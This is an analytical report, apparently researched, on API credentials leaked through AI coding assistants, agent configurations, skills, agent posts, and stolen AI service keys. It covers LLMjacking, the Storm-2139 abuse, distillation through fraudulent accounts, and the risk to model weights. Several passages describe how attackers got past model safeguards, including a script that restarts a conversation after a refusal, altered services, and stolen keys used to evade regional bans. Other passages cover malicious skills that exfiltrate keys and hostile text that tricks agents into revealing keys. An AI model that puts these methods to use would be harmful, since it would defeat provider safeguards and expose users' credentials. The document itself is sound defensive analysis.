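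According to the main findings, none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, but another passage in the paper says that 12 did not, which would mean that two did. Only two noticed security problems in the results without the task pointing them out. One did so by asking the assistant whether any concerns remained, much like the self-check that worked best for Singh and colleagues.

The researchers had interviewed the developers about security just before the coding session, so the topic should have been fresh in their minds. Several developers had described the relevant risks themselves. But the work was unpaid, and nobody would use the code. One participant said he was satisfied with the result for the study but would not have been satisfied with it in his job.

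Bappy and colleagues conclude that developers who use assistants tend to think about security when they review code instead of when they write it. This could make credentials easier to miss, because a reviewer has to spot a key among unfamiliar lines, whereas a developer who typed it knows it is there. One participant named hard-coded API keys as one of the clearest signs of insecure code, and the researchers add that a quick review of AI output can easily miss them. Another participant admitted that he had become "lazy" and no longer read every line.

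The study did not count leaked credentials or include developers working without an assistant. It describes how assistants could increase leaks but doesn't show that they do. An assistant could also reduce leaks, by writing code that reads keys from settings by default or by warning a developer who pastes a key into the code.

Experiments that compare developers with and without an assistant address the question more directly, but their results differ. Morkonda and colleagues summarise two. Perry and colleagues found that developers with an assistant were more likely to write insecure code. Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference, though their tasks involved low-level programming in C, where credentials rarely come up. Both experiments looked at security flaws in general, so neither gives a rate for hard-coded credentials.

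### How well the evidence supports each claim

Commits marked as assisted by Claude Code contained more credentials in mid-2025, mostly because they were larger. By December 2025, when GitGuardian's series ends, the difference per commit had disappeared. No comparable rate for 2026 appears to be public for Claude Code or any other assistant, so the figure of "twice as many" should not be applied to current models.

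Controlled tests leave little doubt that AI assistants write credentials into code when nobody tells them not to. How often they do it depends on the model, the surrounding code and the instructions. Many of these credentials are invented, and become dangerous only if someone deploys the program unchanged. Nobody has measured what share of the credentials in real AI-assisted commits came from the assistant.

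None of these studies tests whether a developer who used an AI assistant would have leaked fewer credentials working alone, so the answer remains unknown. For a company deciding whether to allow assistants, this is the most important question. A trial could test it by giving an assistant to randomly chosen developers, having all participants build an app that needs real keys, and scanning what they publish.

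## Credentials handed to AI agents

An AI agent needs credentials to use outside services, such as a token for the site that stores a company's documents or a cloud key to put a program online. Ordinary programs need credentials too, but they handle them the same way on every run. An agent reads files and program output, decides what to do next and writes text that other people may see, so a key can end up somewhere nobody planned.

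### Four routes

Suppose Ana asks an agent to translate her website and gives it a new key for the translation service. The key could leak in several ways:

- In a configuration file. Ana writes the key into the file that lists the agent's tools, then publishes the file with her project.
- In the agent's written instructions. She explains the job in a text file, includes the key, and shares the file so that others can reuse it.
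- In program output. A script prints the key while Ana is looking for a bug. The agent reads whatever the script prints, so the key becomes part of the model's input.
- In what the agent posts or commits. The agent copies the key into a message, a log or a commit.

Program output is the odd case, because the key reaches a model but not necessarily any person.

### Keys in configuration files

An agent that uses MCP has a configuration file that lists the tool programs it can use, called MCP servers. Developers often put each server's credential in the same file. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique credentials in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 (8.8%) worked when the company found them. The 24,008 were fewer than one in a thousand of the credentials the company detected that year, but MCP had existed only since November 2024.

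Some servers' setup guides encourage users to hardcode credentials. GitGuardian cites instructions for the design tool Figma that show `--figma-api-key=YOUR-KEY` inside the configuration file, and database examples with the username and password written into the address. GitGuardian doesn't estimate how many of the 24,008 credentials came from people following such guides.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), the instructions for many agent frameworks have developers keep keys in unencrypted environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program. This keeps the key out of the published file, but the agent and the programs it starts can usually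 still read it.

A configuration file can also contain credentials that nobody typed into it. Claude Code asks before it runs a command, and the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* that the program then saves the approved command verbatim, including any database password in it, in a settings file in the project folder.

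The security company Apiiro reported in November 2026 that it had found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public repositories. According to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), 1,122 of 104,185 public copies of Claude Code's settings file contained real credentials, 1,379 in all. The other 1,160 credentials were in old commits, shared settings and saved agent conversations. (InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) mistakenly gives 1,122, the number of files, as the number of credentials.) Apiiro did not test whether any of the credentials worked.

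GitGuardian's *What Five Months of the Enterprise Good Samaritan Program Taught Us* lists 31,088 credentials found in the same settings file across 23,276 repositories. GitGuardian found that 5,343 of the credentials were live when it detected them. The live ones alone are more than twice Apiiro's total, so the two companies must have searched different sets of files or used very different filters.

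Apiiro reproduced the problem with recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, according to Cornelißen. The cause is how Claude Code stores approvals, so a better model would not fix it. IT Post reports that Anthropic's head of Claude Code said the company was considering a way to strip credentials from the file.

The settings file can also leak through npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The security company Lakera built a scanner that found the file in 428 of roughly 46,500 packages, and 33 of those files contained live credentials, according to *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* on bdtechtalks.

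### Keys in skills

A skill is a set of instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a particular task. The agent's software puts the instructions into the model's input, and the agent runs the scripts. People share skills through online marketplaces.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a random tenth of the 170,226 skills on the SkillsMP marketplace. The researchers searched these 17,022 skills for signs of risky credential handling and ran the 3,156 suspicious ones with Claude Code in an isolated environment. They supplied fake keys, each with a unique marker, to trace where each key went. Three reviewers then judged whether a skill had a good reason to send a key where it did.

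They concluded that 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. In 83 of these, the author had built the skill to attack its users. One advertised weather forecasts but sent the user's credential file to its maker. The other 437 were careless:

| Where the credential appeared | Skills | Separate problems |
|---|---|---|
| Program output, such as debugging messages | 352 | 1,007 |
| Source code, documentation or configuration files | 107 | 249 |
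| Command-line arguments and web addresses | 77 | 110 |
| Leftover files, such as command histories | 5 | 5 |

Some skills appear in more than one row. Debugging messages account for 59% of all 1,708 problems, including those in malicious skills. The 73.5% given in the paper's summary covers only problems in careless skills.

Chen and colleagues also describe 466 of the 520 skills as leaking during normal use, but their results suggest a lower number. Only 283 skills leaked the key in at least two of three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked it in at most one, and the researchers flagged them because of further runs in which the skill processed hostile text.

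About 72% of the skills with hard-coded credentials had commit messages that mentioned an AI assistant. The researchers take this as evidence that coding assistants spread bad habits. But people who write skills for AI agents probably use AI assistants more than most, and the study gives no comparable figure for skills without hard-coded credentials.

After the researchers reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the hard-coded cases (about 98 of 107). The same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories. The researchers do not report whether the owners revoked the credentials, or how many of the 352 skills that print credentials were fixed.

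### Has a key leaked if only a model has read it?

Suppose Ana's script prints her key, and the agent reads it, finishes the translation and does nothing else with it. Chen and colleagues would count this as a leak, because they define leakage as exposure to any recipient or channel that a skill neither declares nor needs, and a translation skill doesn't need to show the model its key. Ana's key may not count as exposed under the definition used in the scans of GitHub and Hugging Face, where an exposed credential was one that people who weren't meant to have it could read.

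A practical reason for the stricter view is that text in a model's input tends to get copied. Kenney and colleagues list conversation histories, logs, the agent's long-term memory, generated code and error messages as places where it can end up. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the key has also left Ana's machine. One key pasted into ChatGPT ended up in 1,131 public datasets. Some people also publish their agents' logs. In *scan-for-secrets 0.1*, Willison (2026) describes a scanner he wrote because he likes to share transcripts of his Claude Code sessions and worried that they might contain his API keys. Hostile text can also trick an agent into revealing a key it has read.

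On the other hand, every key in use passes through programs that could leak it, and calling all those keys leaked would make the word useless. If the model runs on Ana's own computer and she keeps no history, there may be no lasting copy.

It seems more accurate to call the key "at risk" until an unauthorized person can read it. Ana still has reason to rotate it if the input went to an outside company or a stored log, because she can no longer find and delete every copy.

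The result of the skills study depends heavily on the definition used. The 107 skills with hard-coded credentials had already made their authors' keys public. They make up 0.6% of the sample, close to the 0.5% of hosted AI apps in which Gu and colleagues detected hard-coded credentials. Most of the remaining skills instead put their users' keys at risk when they run.

### What agents post and commit

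OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. It keeps its memory and files in a workspace designed as a Git repository so users can back it up. The workspace also holds session logs and tool output, which may contain keys that the user pasted or the agent fetched. The documentation recommends a private repository, but some users made theirs public.

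GitGuardian (2026) found 181 unique credentials in public repositories with "clawdbot" or "moltbot" in their names, and 65 still worked. One gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation, and another gave full control of a financial technology company's server cluster. GitGuardian emailed 38 developers to warn them. Its search would have missed any workspace under another name.

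OpenClaw users may also give their agents more powerful credentials than necessary. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* counts more than 127 skills that request private keys or passwords, including the master passwords of password managers.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had a much larger leak. Outsiders could reach Moltbook's own tokens, which Fortune (2026) described as "API keys for 1.5 million agents". According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, each token let its holder take over one agent's account on the site. The tokens did not give access to the models behind the agents, and the 1.5 million accounts belonged to only about 17,000 people.

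Moltbook, not the agents, leaked these tokens. Its database lacked the rules that should have limited what visitors could read, so a key in the website's code, of a type meant to be public, gave access to the whole database. But Wiz also found OpenAI keys in some of the 4,060 private conversations between agents. Those keys could have given an intruder access to a paid AI service. Wiz does not say how many it found.

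Agents also posted key-like strings in public. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched about 483,000 Moltbook posts and comments from nine days and found 572 matches for API key patterns, from 101 agents. They did not report testing the matches, so some could be placeholders or keys that a language model invented.

### What an agent on a developer's machine could read

An agent that runs under a developer's account can usually read the same files as the developer, unless its access is restricted. Data from the Shai-Hulud 2 attack gives an idea of what those files contain. In November 2025, attackers added malicious code to hundreds of npm packages. When someone installed one, the code searched the machine for credentials and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories, where researchers could study them.

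The malware's scan found 8.3 million strings, 339,000 of them unique, but many were false alarms, including strings from the malware itself. GitGuardian filtered the results, searched the captured environment variables again, and found 33,185 unique credentials from 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 still worked when the company tested them. Owners had probably revoked others by then.

On average, there were about five unique credentials per machine and one live credential for every two machines. Credentials were unevenly spread, and 5% of the machines had more than 100. Each live credential appeared in about eight places. GitGuardian's yearly report describes these as places on the same machine. However, its earlier analysis explains that the malware used stolen GitHub tokens to upload other victims' data, which would have copied those tokens across many repositories.

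Build servers, which compile and test code automatically, made up 59% of the machines in GitGuardian's data, although GitGuardian presents the data as describing developers' workstations. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* reports a separate analysis by Wiz in which only 23% of the captured environment files came from developers' machines. The average for a personal laptop could therefore be quite different.

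The malware collected these credentials, so the data shows what an AI agent could have read, but not whether any agent did. In an earlier attack, in 2025, malicious versions of packages for Nx, a tool for building software, did use AI command-line tools already installed on victims' machines to search for credentials, according to Ganesan.

### Keeping the key away from the model

The main proposed remedy is to let the agent use a service without ever holding the key. A separate program, often called a broker or proxy, holds it instead. In Ana's case it would work like this:

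1. Ana stores her translation key in the broker, where the agent cannot read it.
2. The agent sends the broker a request containing the text to translate, but no key.
3. The broker checks that the request is for a permitted service and within set limits on size and frequency.
4. The broker adds the key and sends the request to the translation service.
5. The service replies to the broker, which passes the translation to the agent.

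*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes such a broker for AI agents in healthcare. An intruder who took over an agent could still send requests through the broker, but could not copy the key and use it elsewhere. This protection also depends on removing other copies of the key, because the agent can read any copy that Ana leaves in an old settings file.

A broker can restrict the agent further by accepting only particular actions. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose giving the agent permission, tied to its current session, to make requests of a fixed form. They built a prototype and wrote a plan for testing it against hostile text and tool misuse.

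In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested a finished product made by their employer, Corvic AI, so the evaluation was not independent. They ran code inside the product's isolated environment and gave it access to one service at a time, first an economic data service and then GitHub. They made 16 checks and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand.

All 16 checks passed. The code contained no credential but made a logged-in request to GitHub. The researchers found no key in the environment variables or in 12 places where keys are commonly stored. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained a key. OpenAI's service rejected a request because it had no key, so the broker had not sent OpenAI the GitHub credential.

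The request to the economic data service failed because the broker was set up to put the key in the request's header, while the service reads it from the web address. The researchers scored this failure separately. No key leaked, but the failure weakens the other checks made with that service. Without a successful request, the researchers cannot show that the broker was attaching the key at all. The GitHub results are stronger because the same experiment included a request that worked.

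Kenney and colleagues did not include an AI agent under attack in their evaluation. They suggest a standard test of agents against hostile text as the most valuable next step. They also did not test what happens if a permitted service redirects a request or an intruder controls that service, or verify how the product encrypts stored keys or separates its customers.

Even a perfect broker would not limit what the key permits. If Ana's key can delete files, an agent that makes a mistake or follows hostile instructions can delete them through the broker. The researchers scored each risk on a scale that runs up to 25, based on judgement rather than measurement. By their scores, a broker reduces the risk of pasting a key into a prompt from 25 to 4, but reduces the risk from a key with too many permissions only from 20 to 15.

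### Hardware-bound credentials

A broker still holds an ordinary key, so anyone who breaks into the broker can copy it and use it from another machine. Ganesan proposes replacing such keys with credentials that cannot leave a secure chip. People already use a similar method, called a passkey, to log in to websites, but it normally requires a person to approve each login. The proposal adapts it for agents:

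1. When Ana connects the agent to a service, the chip creates a private key for that service alone. She signs a statement of what the agent may do, and until when.
2. To log in, the agent asks a separate program, the authenticator, to act for it. The service sends a random message for the chip to sign.
3. The authenticator checks that Ana's statement permits the action. If the action is risky, such as publishing a package, it asks her to approve it on her phone.
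4. The chip signs the message together with the service's address. The address comes from the software that runs the agent, so the model cannot substitute another one.
5. The service checks the signature and issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key.

Even if malware like Shai-Hulud 2 read every file on Ana's laptop, it would find no reusable key for that service. A copied access token would be useless without the chip. The service could also identify the person who had authorised the agent, whereas an ordinary key doesn't show whether Ana or her agent is using it.

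Ganesan has not built a full implementation, so nobody has tested these protections in practice. The design does not protect against an intruder with administrator rights on the machine, and an agent could still misuse any action that Ana had allowed it to take without separate approval. Services would also have to support the method. For those that don't, the authenticator would fall back on a broker with an ordinary token, which a thief could still copy.

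## Using a model through someone else's key

An AI company's API key lets whoever holds it send requests to a model and read its answers. Almost anyone can open their own account for most commercial models, so a stolen key is worth taking only if the owner's account offers something a new one would not.

Suppose Ana adds a chatbot to her website and pays an AI company for the model behind it. She publishes the key by mistake, and a stranger copies it. The stranger could gain:

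- Ana's money, because the company bills her for every request.
- Ana's identity. The company's records show her account, so it may ban her if the stranger breaks its rules.
- Ana's usage limits, which may be much higher than those of a new customer.
- Ana's region, if the stranger lives somewhere the company does not do business.
- Ana's special permissions. If the company lets her test an unreleased model, her key may work for that model as well.

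The model's weights stay on the company's servers, and the stranger loses access when Ana revokes the key. The key doesn't automatically switch off the company's safeguards, so the model still refuses some requests and the company can still screen what the stranger sends. The cloud security company Sysdig found a script, written for use with stolen access, that abandoned a conversation whenever the model refused and started a new one. The stranger has less to fear from a ban, since it would fall on Ana's account.

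### 11,496 live keys in public datasets

In Truffle Security's scan of Hugging Face datasets, Ayrey counted 11,496 live keys for AI providers in 1,210 datasets. GitGuardian detected far more credentials for AI services on GitHub in 2025, 1.28 million, but did not report how many of them worked.

| Provider | Live keys |
|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 1,429 |
| OpenAI | 742 |
| DeepSeek | 667 |
| Azure OpenAI (Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI models) | 174 |
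| xAI | 162 |
| Anthropic | 26 |
| Others, including Groq | About 8,300 |

The last row is the total minus the other rows. It is approximate because Ayrey counts Azure deployments (models that a customer has set up) instead of keys.

Ayrey estimates that thieves could use these keys to run up at least $920,000 a year in charges. The estimate covers only the OpenAI and Anthropic keys and assumes that each one can spend $100 a month, the default limit for a new paying customer at both companies:

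(742 + 26) × $100 × 12 = $921,600

This would be a floor, as Ayrey calls it, only if every key opened an account with $100 to spend. A limit is the most that an account may spend, and the account may hold much less. Ayrey argues that every live key belongs to an account with at least the default limit, but describes OpenAI's $100 limit as applying to accounts that have set up billing. Some services also recognise a key as valid after its allowance has run out. Truffle Security never used the keys to run a model, so it could not tell which accounts had money.

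The estimate also counts keys, while the limits apply to accounts. If Ana had published two keys from one account, a thief could still spend only $100 a month in total. Ayrey does not say how many accounts the 768 keys belonged to.

Other assumptions make the estimate too low. OpenAI's limits rise in steps to $50,000 a month, and Anthropic's reach $200,000. A single Anthropic key at the highest limit could cost its owner more in a month than the estimate for all 768 keys together. Ayrey found 160 OpenAI keys belonging to organisations and 34 belonging to automated services. Ayrey expects these to have high limits but did not check. The calculation also leaves out 93% of the AI keys in the scan.

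The yearly figure also holds only if every key works for twelve months and a thief spends up to the limit each month. Someone who normally spends $5 would probably notice a bill for $100. If only one account in ten had money and the owners revoked their keys after a month, the loss would be $7,680. The true figure could be much lower or much higher than $920,000, depending mostly on a few accounts with high limits.

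### LLMjacking

Sysdig coined "LLMjacking" for using a language model through stolen access. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes the first case the company found. Intruders broke into a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for web apps, and stole cloud credentials from it. The owner had not published them, so this theft differed from copying a key off GitHub.

The intruders had a script that could check credentials for ten AI services. It sent deliberately faulty requests because the error messages showed whether a credential gave access to a model, without the model having to run. The intruders also checked whether the owner was recording prompts. Their traffic matched that of OAI Reverse Proxy, a program that lets many people send requests through a shared pool of keys without seeing the keys. Brucato took this as a sign that the intruders meant to sell access, although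 the article doesn't document a sale.

Brucato calculated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. At the time, Amazon's cloud let a new customer process up to 500,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per minute with Anthropic's Claude 2. The average price was $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, and the calculation assumes that the intruder uses four regions at once:

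500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 per day

This is a worst-case estimate, not a bill anyone received. It assumes that the intruder runs at the limit all day in every region. Doing so would also use up the owner's allowance, which might stop the owner's own programs from working.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day for a newer and more expensive model, Claude 3 Opus. It also reports that intruders sent more than 85,000 requests over several months, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July 2024. About 95% of the prompts were role-play, much of it sexual. Some intruders turned on models that the owner had never enabled, and some switched off prompt recording. The sample leaves out intruders who checked for recording and stayed away, and they may have had other purposes.

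By late 2026, some victims had lost money on this scale. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases that its security company Mandiant investigated. According to David's *LLMjacking* (2026), some victims received more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and some lost $1 million in total before they cut off the access. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) also uses the $1 million figure in its headline.

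These bills probably came from cloud accounts or large business contracts, not the kind of key in Ayrey's estimate. An account at OpenAI's highest standard limit could spend $50,000 in a month, half of what some victims lost in a day. A cloud credential that can turn on and run models may therefore be far more valuable to a thief than a key from an AI company, even though scanners don't count it as an AI key.

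### Storm-2139

The clearest known case of criminals using publicly exposed keys involves a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group's members collected credentials from public sources and used them to get into customers' accounts with AI services, including Azure OpenAI. They altered what the services could do and resold access with instructions for making harmful images. Buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

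Microsoft divides the group into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. In December 2024 it filed a lawsuit in Virginia against ten unnamed people, and it obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. teiss reports that Microsoft discovered the abuse in July 2024 and that the group also appeared to target OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google.

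This is only the account of Microsoft, the plaintiff, but it supports the point that a key does not remove safeguards. Microsoft says the group needed deliberate effort and special tools to get around them.

The size of the business is uncertain. Microsoft does not say how many keys the group used or what the abuse cost. Someone claimed in an email to Microsoft's lawyers that one proxy selling such access had more than 3,500 users. That number may be wrong, because the lawyers were also hearing from suspected members who wanted to blame one another.

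### The xAI keys

On 2 March 2025, GitGuardian's scanner found an API key for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a public GitHub repository. A member of xAI's technical staff had committed a settings file containing the key. GitGuardian automatically emailed the employee, as it does for hundreds of other leaks, and did not investigate further.

Almost two months later, the security researcher Philippe Caturegli found the same key, which still worked, and wrote about it on LinkedIn. GitGuardian then checked which models the key could access. They included xAI's public Grok models, an apparently unreleased model (grok-2.5V), a development version (research-grok-2p5v-1018) and private models with names such as "tweet-rejector" and "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports at least 60 private or fine-tuned models in total.

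GitGuardian emailed xAI on 30 April. Twelve hours later, the company asked GitGuardian to submit the report through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security problems. A few hours after that, someone deleted the repository, and the key stopped working.

Anyone with the key could send requests to unreleased models, but it is less clear what an intruder could have learned from them. Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian told KrebsOnSecurity that some of the models appeared to have been trained further on data from SpaceX or Tesla. Someone with the key might have been able to extract some of that data by questioning the models. GitGuardian stopped its investigation before trying this, and called its view of the models' training data speculation. Neither account reports that anyone misused the key or that it allowed changes to a model.

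Another xAI key leaked in July 2025, when a software developer at the US Department of Government Efficiency uploaded a script containing it to GitHub. *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk* (Tom's Guide, citing TechRadar) reports that the key gave access to at least 52 private models, including grok-4-0709, then the latest version of Grok. The key kept working for some time after the leak.

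Both keys belonged to people with unusual access. The 162 live xAI keys in Ayrey's scan may be ordinary customers' keys, and nobody has reported that they gave access to anything beyond the public models.

### Resale prices in 2026

A thief can sell access to a model instead of using it. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) described a marketplace called silver.inc that offered models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the usual price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

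The researchers, from the company Pillar Security, had set up decoy AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. They linked some of the activity to silver.inc, which typically tested a server two to eight hours after somebody scanned it. The targets were mainly servers that required no credential, such as a company's test machine or customer-service chatbot. The case is good evidence that people sell stolen access, but it doesn't show that leaked keys are the main source.

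Morin (2026) writes in *LLMjacking*, published by Sysdig, that this kind of theft has become an "industrialized cybercrime marketplace". Morin's main new evidence is the same investigation by Cohen and Fogel, so *LLMjacking* shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

The newest price, from Google's report, is about $60 a month for an unlimited plan from a service called Jet Night. Google believes the service runs on stolen keys, according to David. Keys at the default limit would suit such a service poorly, because a customer who used $500 worth of a model in a month would exhaust five of them. The seller would need a constant stream of new keys, some accounts with high limits, or customers who use little.

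### Do leaked keys weaken controls on access?

AI companies restrict some uses of their models by checking who a customer is, where the customer is and what the customer may do. One could argue that leaked keys undermine all of this:

1. Companies apply these checks to accounts.
2. A service treats anyone with a working key as the account's owner.
3. Working keys with the necessary permissions are easy to find.
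4. People whom the checks would stop have no easier way in.

The first two premises are mostly right. A company that verified Ana's identity when she opened her account has learned nothing about the stranger using her key. This makes misuse harder to trace, and criminals such as Storm-2139 have taken advantage of it.

However, companies can also examine the traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company used internet addresses, technical details of the requests and information from other companies to trace thousands of accounts to three Chinese AI developers. If Ana's key is normally used for a few hundred requests a day from one server and is suddenly used for thousands from another country, her provider has a reason to block the key.

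A stolen key and a false location can together get a user around a regional ban. Sysdig found someone at a Russian university using stolen Amazon credentials to get help from Claude with a student project on building a chatbot, at a time when Amazon restricted its services in Russia. The credentials supplied an account that Amazon accepted. Sysdig believes the person reached the model through a bot hosted outside Russia, which would have concealed where the requests came from.

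Whether the third premise holds depends on the model. Ayrey's scan shows that keys for ordinary commercial models are plentiful. If a company restricts a model because it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, a leaked key is useful only if its owner has permission to use that model. The company would also have to accept the key without a further check, such as whether the request comes from the approved organisation's network.

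None of the cases described here involved a model restricted for those reasons. The closest evidence is the xAI leaks, which show that people accidentally publish keys to private models and that such a key can keep working for almost two months. The more organisations a company approves, the more likely one of them is to make the same mistake. The small number of suitable keys is only partly reassuring, because a single leak could defeat the restriction until somebody noticed it.

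The fourth premise is the weakest. Someone who wants to avoid an identity check can open an account with false details or pay a reseller. Both are more predictable than using a found key, which may belong to an account with no funds and could stop working at any moment.

### Stolen keys and distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies do this with their own models, but many forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Distillation gives a developer an imitation of some of the model's abilities, but not its weights. It requires a great many outputs, so limits on accounts and usage are an obvious defence, but someone with a large supply of stolen keys might get around them.

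In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the three companies bought access from commercial resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced them as Anthropic banned them.

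Someone had opened these accounts under false pretences rather than taking over real customers' accounts. Two other details support this reading. Anthropic noticed that some of the accounts linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods, which would be odd if unrelated victims were being billed. It also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups in response, because these were the most common ways to set up fraudulent accounts.

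OpenAI made a similar accusation the same month. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

Three US agencies widened the accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on distillation (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The executive summary lists several routes:

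- the AI companies' own APIs
- cloud providers
- aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one service and hide details about the user
- "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that get around regional bans
- premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared by teams of developers

This list does not include stolen keys. The agencies also advise AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and subscriptions with unusually heavy use. Both checks would be better at catching accounts opened for distillation than at catching the use of a key stolen from an established customer.

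In the advisory, the agencies say DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025. This timing error doesn't bear directly on the routes, but it is a reason to be cautious about the advisory's account of particular models.

By a rough calculation, the leaked keys found so far would have supplied very little of the 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's figures imply about 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, the 26 live Anthropic keys in Ayrey's scan would yield about 17,000 exchanges, or 0.1% of the total. Keys from other places would add to this, and one good cloud credential could supply many more. At the peak rate that Sysdig recorded, 61,000 requests in three hours, an intruder would need about 33 days to send 16 million. Stolen credentials could in principle supply a large campaign, but only if the owner overlooked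 an enormous bill for a month.

A developer could still use stolen keys indirectly, by buying from a reseller without knowing where the access comes from. If Google is right about Jet Night, at least one reseller uses stolen keys, and some transfer stations might too. Anthropic says the resellers get their access through fraudulent accounts and does not mention stolen keys, so revoking every leaked key would have left those accounts open.

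## From a leaked token to private models and weights

Suppose Ana trains a translation model of her own and stores it in a private repository on Hugging Face. Later she publishes an access token for her account by mistake. What a stranger can do with her model depends on the token's scope:

| What the stranger does | What the token must permit | What remains after Ana revokes the token |
|---|---|---|
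| Uses the model by sending it text | Running the model | The answers already received |
| Copies the model by downloading its weights | Reading the repository | A complete copy that works without Ana |
| Alters the model by uploading changed files | Changing the repository | The altered version, until Ana restores the original, and any copies that other people downloaded |

An API key from a commercial AI company normally lets its holder use a model but not download the weights, because the weights stay on the company's servers. News reports may use the phrase "access to a model" for both this and other kinds of access.

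In April 2026, Anthropic had to deal with unauthorized use of Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The key let them use the model for about two weeks. The filters that block dangerous requests about biology were off on that route, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Because the contractors did not get the model's weights, Anthropic could cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about the key.

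Anthropic could not have done that if they had copied the model. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, explains that a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the way its parts fit together. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens of text, and the thief might infer the architecture from the weights. The thief avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

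### Four claims about theft

The fear that a leaked credential could lead to a stolen model depends on four claims:

1. Staff at AI developers leak live credentials.
2. Some of these credentials give access to stored weights.
3. That access is enough to copy the weights out.
4. An intruder would copy them before the owner revoked the credential.

If all four conditions hold for the same credential, an outsider who finds it can steal the model. Combining evidence from different companies doesn't necessarily show that this is possible, because a token leaked by one company can't be used to steal weights stored by another.

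"Private model" is also ambiguous. It could mean a small model that a start-up keeps in a private Hugging Face repository, or the strongest model of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The argument is much stronger for the start-up's model.

### Leaks from the Forbes AI 50

In 2025, Wiz searched GitHub for credentials leaked by companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. Wiz's *Exposure Report* describes a search that went beyond a normal scan of a company's repositories to include old commits, deleted forks, the logs of automated workflows, and gists, which are short files that people share on GitHub.

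The search also covered employees' personal repositories. Wiz started with the people publicly listed as members of each company's GitHub organisation. It then looked for other employees among the organisation's followers, code contributors, accounts with the company's name in their profile, and related accounts on Hugging Face and npm. It also looked for types of AI credential that many scanners miss, such as keys for Perplexity, Groq and Weights & Biases.

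Wiz found "verified" leaks at 65% of the companies. It doesn't define "verified", but the word usually means that the credentials were live. The percentage can't refer to all 50 companies, because 65% of 50 is 32.5. Wiz excluded a few with no GitHub presence, so probably around 30 companies had leaks.

One of the companies with a leak had 14 organisation members but no public repositories, so a scan of the company's own repositories would have found nothing. The largest company without a leak had 60 public repositories and 28 members, which implies that every company with a larger presence on GitHub had leaked something.

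The study has no comparison group, so it does not show that AI companies leak more than other software companies. Some companies on the list do not mainly develop models. Crusoe, for example, builds data centres. Wiz, which sells security products, also does not report how many credentials it found or what share of them could do serious damage.

Even so, staff at AI developers very likely do leak working credentials. An employee of xAI, which trains some of the largest models, published a key in 2025.

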